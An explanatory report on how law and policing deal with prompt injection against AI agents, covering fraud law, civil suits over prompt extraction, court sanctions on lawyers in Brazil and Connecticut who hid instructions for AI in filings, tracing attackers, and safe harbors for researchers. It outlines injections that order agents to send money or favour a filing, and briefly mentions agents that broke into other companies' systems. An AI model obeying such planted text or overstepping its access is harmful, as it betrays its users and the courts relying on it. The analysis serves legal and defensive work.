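When an attacker takes money, prosecutors can avoid the argument about access by using fraud law. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicted that American prosecutors would add wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, to any hacking charge. Fraud usually requires a false statement made to get money, and the website that told agents a $3 license would fix a software error made one. An injection that only orders an agent to send $5,000 contains no false statement, so it is harder to prosecute as fraud. A defendant could also argue that a machine can't be deceived. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 rules out that defense because it covers false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement.

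### Lawsuits and punishments so far

A search of US Justice Department announcements, court documents, law-firm alerts and news reports in English and Portuguese, up to early December 2026, found no criminal prosecution for planting an indirect prompt injection. This doesn't show that the conduct is lawful, because victims may not have noticed, investigators may have had no suspect, and prosecutors may have used a more familiar charge or kept a case sealed.

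The best-known civil suits concern direct injection. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports OpenEvidence's claim that Pathway Medical tried dozens of times to extract the system's secrets while posing as a medical provider in Florida. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway Medical (2025) argued that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence hadn't shown that Pathway obtained any computer information.

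No court decided the question. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, another defendant, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health the same month. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the last case ended a year later.

Courts have punished several people who hid instructions in legal filings. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls a May 2026 ruling by a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. The lawyers had hidden an instruction to give their filing only superficial scrutiny. The court's AI system flagged it, and the lawyers were fined about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. At about five reais to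 the dollar, the fine was roughly a tenth of the R$842,500 claim.

A bar association in Rondônia also suspended a lawyer under investigation, as Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported in June, and one in Paraíba suspended two more in July, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026). The practice reached Brazil's Supreme Court in September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer in that case admitted it and said he had acted out of anguish. On October 1, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer for a defendant in the January 8 coup case R$5,000, or about $1,000, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026).

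In Connecticut, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss clinic hid instructions in a filing, in 3-point white type, telling any AI model to agree with it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court noticed unusual white space on the page. The judge objected to a secret message that the other side couldn't see or answer, and took away the man's right to file electronically. *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (SC Media, 2026) describes this as apparently the first such sanction in an American court. The man said he had been auditing the court's systems.

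The Connecticut court didn't use AI to process documents, and one of the Brazilian justices said he didn't use it for his votes. The injections could not have influenced either one, but the attackers still faced punishment. They were easy to identify because their names were on the filings.

Even so, the fines may be too low to deter lawyers. Suppose a court catches one hidden instruction in ten and fines the lawyer a tenth of the claim. The expected fine is 1 percent of the claim, so a lawyer who keeps 30 percent of any winnings profits on average if the instruction raises the chance of winning by more than about 3 percentage points. The risk of suspension is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

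The nearest criminal case involves AI as a tool for fraud. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and defraud companies of $129 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that police arrested two of them in Spain and one in Britain, and that extradition requests were pending. None has been convicted. The case shows that American prosecutors can get suspects arrested in Europe when the losses are large.

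### From the planted text to a person

Suppose an agent has forwarded someone's tax documents to a stranger. An investigator has four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's logs | Which email or page the agent read, and what it did next | The company may not keep them, or they may omit the page's text |
| The planted text | What the attacker wanted and where the data or money was to go | Anyone can copy an injection, so similar wording doesn't prove common authorship |
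| The hosting account | Sign-up details, login times and network addresses | The account may be stolen, or its user may hide behind other machines |
| The destination | Who controls a bank account, wallet, server or mailbox | Free mailboxes and rented servers may need no real name |

The investigator usually starts with the logs, because without them the victim may not know which of a hundred pages contained the injection. The investigator then needs a copy of the text as the agent saw it. A warrant or court order lets the investigator ask the host for the identity of whoever posted the text, and the destination's provider for the identity of whoever controls the destination. If both identify the same person, the evidence is much stronger than either identification alone.

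A prompt injection in a comment on somebody else's blog is harder to trace than one in an email, because it isn't tied to a sender's account or a particular recipient. The blog's owner didn't write the comment and may have kept only a nickname and a network address, if anything. By the time the victim notices the theft, the commenter may have edited or deleted the text. The agent's log may list only the page's address, and a website can show agents different text from what an investigator sees later. If the blog is abroad, its records may be deleted before a court order comes through.

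OpenEvidence could identify an attacker much more easily because the prompts, the accounts that sent them and the logs were all on its own service. It could name a person as a defendant even though he had allegedly registered with someone else's medical identification number, according to DarrowEverett's *Generative AI and Trade Secrets*. In an indirect attack, that evidence may be divided among three companies in three countries.

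Attackers who steal money have to receive it somewhere, which can help identify them. The fake $3 license linked to a checkout page run by Stripe, a payment company that has to send the proceeds to a bank account. Cryptocurrency is harder to trace to a name, but its transfers are usually public, and an exchange may identify the owner when they convert it into ordinary money. Someone who steals only documents can have them sent to a disposable mailbox. A vandal who tells agents to delete a database needs nothing sent back, so investigators may be able to trace them only as far as the hosting account. In the attack on Cline, the intruder's GitHub account suggested they were a bounty hunter but didn't reveal their name.

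### Arrests and takedowns in the denial-of-service market

*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, tested whether police action made another cheap online attack less common. For a few tens of dollars a month, "booter" services flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. The researchers ran decoy servers that booters tried to use to send traffic at victims, which gave them five years of attack counts. They used a statistical model of the weekly counts to look for drops after each intervention.

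Widely publicized court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader action worked better. In 2016, Hack Forums closed the section of its site where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI combined arrests with the seizure of many booter websites, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning potential customers that booters were illegal, and the number of attacks in Britain stopped growing while the campaign ran.

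The comparison with earlier weeks can't fully rule out other causes, but Collier and colleagues' explanation is persuasive. In their slides on the study, they recommend targeting the people who manage booters' servers, whose work is tedious and low-status. Many customers are casual users who may lose interest if buying an attack becomes difficult or worrying.

Repeating the tactic worked less well. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that a wave of seizures in December 2022 cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent, but attacks recovered within about six weeks. The seizures therefore prevented at most about two and a half normal weeks of attacks. Another wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two largest booters survived both. Police also ran fake booters, which may have made customers wonder whether the next booter they paid was a trap.

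Prompt injection has no comparable market for police to close. Attackers can write or copy a line of text, and the surveys found little sign of criminals selling injection kits. Warnings might still discourage pranksters and marketers who don't realize the practice could be illegal. If somebody starts selling injections as a service, the service's payment accounts and server managers would be good targets for police.

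### Indictments and sanctions against state hackers

A government that orders an attack won't normally arrest the people who carried it out. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of Russia's security service and two hackers over a break-in at Yahoo. Canadian police arrested one of the hackers, Karim Baratov, who lived in Ontario, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The two officers never stood trial in the United States. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, the Chinese company that sold access to email inboxes, and two Chinese police officers, but had none of them in custody.

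An indictment still limits where its targets can safely travel, because some countries might extradite them. That matters most to contractors like Baratov, who live abroad or want to. An indictment may also put pressure on a government. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, around the time the United States charged five Chinese military officers. But FireEye also pointed to military reforms in China and to public exposure of Chinese hacking, so the charges can't account for the whole decline.

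Governments can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. Sanctions forbid people and companies from dealing with a named hacker, group or cryptocurrency wallet, which reduces V by making stolen money harder to spend. The United States sanctioned North Korea's Lazarus Group in 2019, but North Korean hackers have kept stealing cryptocurrency. Freezing stolen money quickly reduces V more directly. After the Binance theft, investigators and companies froze or intercepted about 45 percent of the stolen money. Neither measure reduces what a spy gains by reading a minister's email.

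### Companies and researchers within easy reach

A company that deploys an unsafe agent is much easier to find than the person who hijacks the agent. Khanna proposes holding such companies liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable precautions, and cites a 2003 precedent in which the clothing company Guess settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over weak protection against SQL injection. Liability would give the company a reason to prevent losses that now fall on its users, just as American law gave banks a reason to prevent losses from disputed cash withdrawals. However, prompt injection has no known cure, unlike SQL injection, so a reasonable standard would have to focus on what the agent can do, such as whether it can send money without approval.

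The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a company could be liable under existing hacking law for recklessly causing damage if it deliberately turns off an AI system's safeguards while leaving the system connected to outside networks. The firm was discussing AI agents that broke into other companies' systems without any outside attacker. The recklessness offense also requires intentional access without authorization, which would be hard to prove against a company if a stranger had hijacked its agent.

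Researchers are easy to find as well, because they publish under their own names. If a broad law threatens researchers and thieves with the same punishment, it deters researchers much more, because their q is far higher. That could make injections easier for criminals, since fewer people would report flaws before criminals exploit them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the CFAA has no exemption for research. *Van Buren* reduced the criminal risk for some studies, but companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract.

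One remedy is a *safe harbor*, a promise not to prosecute or sue people who test systems in good faith and follow certain rules. In March 2024, 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protections of this kind, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar). Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but private companies can still sue under the act. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) proposes ways to narrow the offense itself so that only the most harmful injections are prosecuted.

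Attackers may also claim to be researchers. The Connecticut litigant called his hidden text an audit, and the person who put a destructive prompt in Amazon's coding tool claimed to be exposing poor security. A safe harbor can handle such claims by setting conditions on conduct instead of motive, such as testing only with permission or on one's own copy, taking no data, and reporting the flaw privately first. Unlike the litigant and the Amazon attacker, Adnan Khan would have a good claim to protection, because he tested Cline's flaw on a copy and spent more than a month trying to reach the company before he published.

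Permission from the AI company that built a model is also limited, because the company can't consent on behalf of the people whose agents use it. A researcher who posts a test injection on a public forum may reach agents belonging to thousands of strangers.
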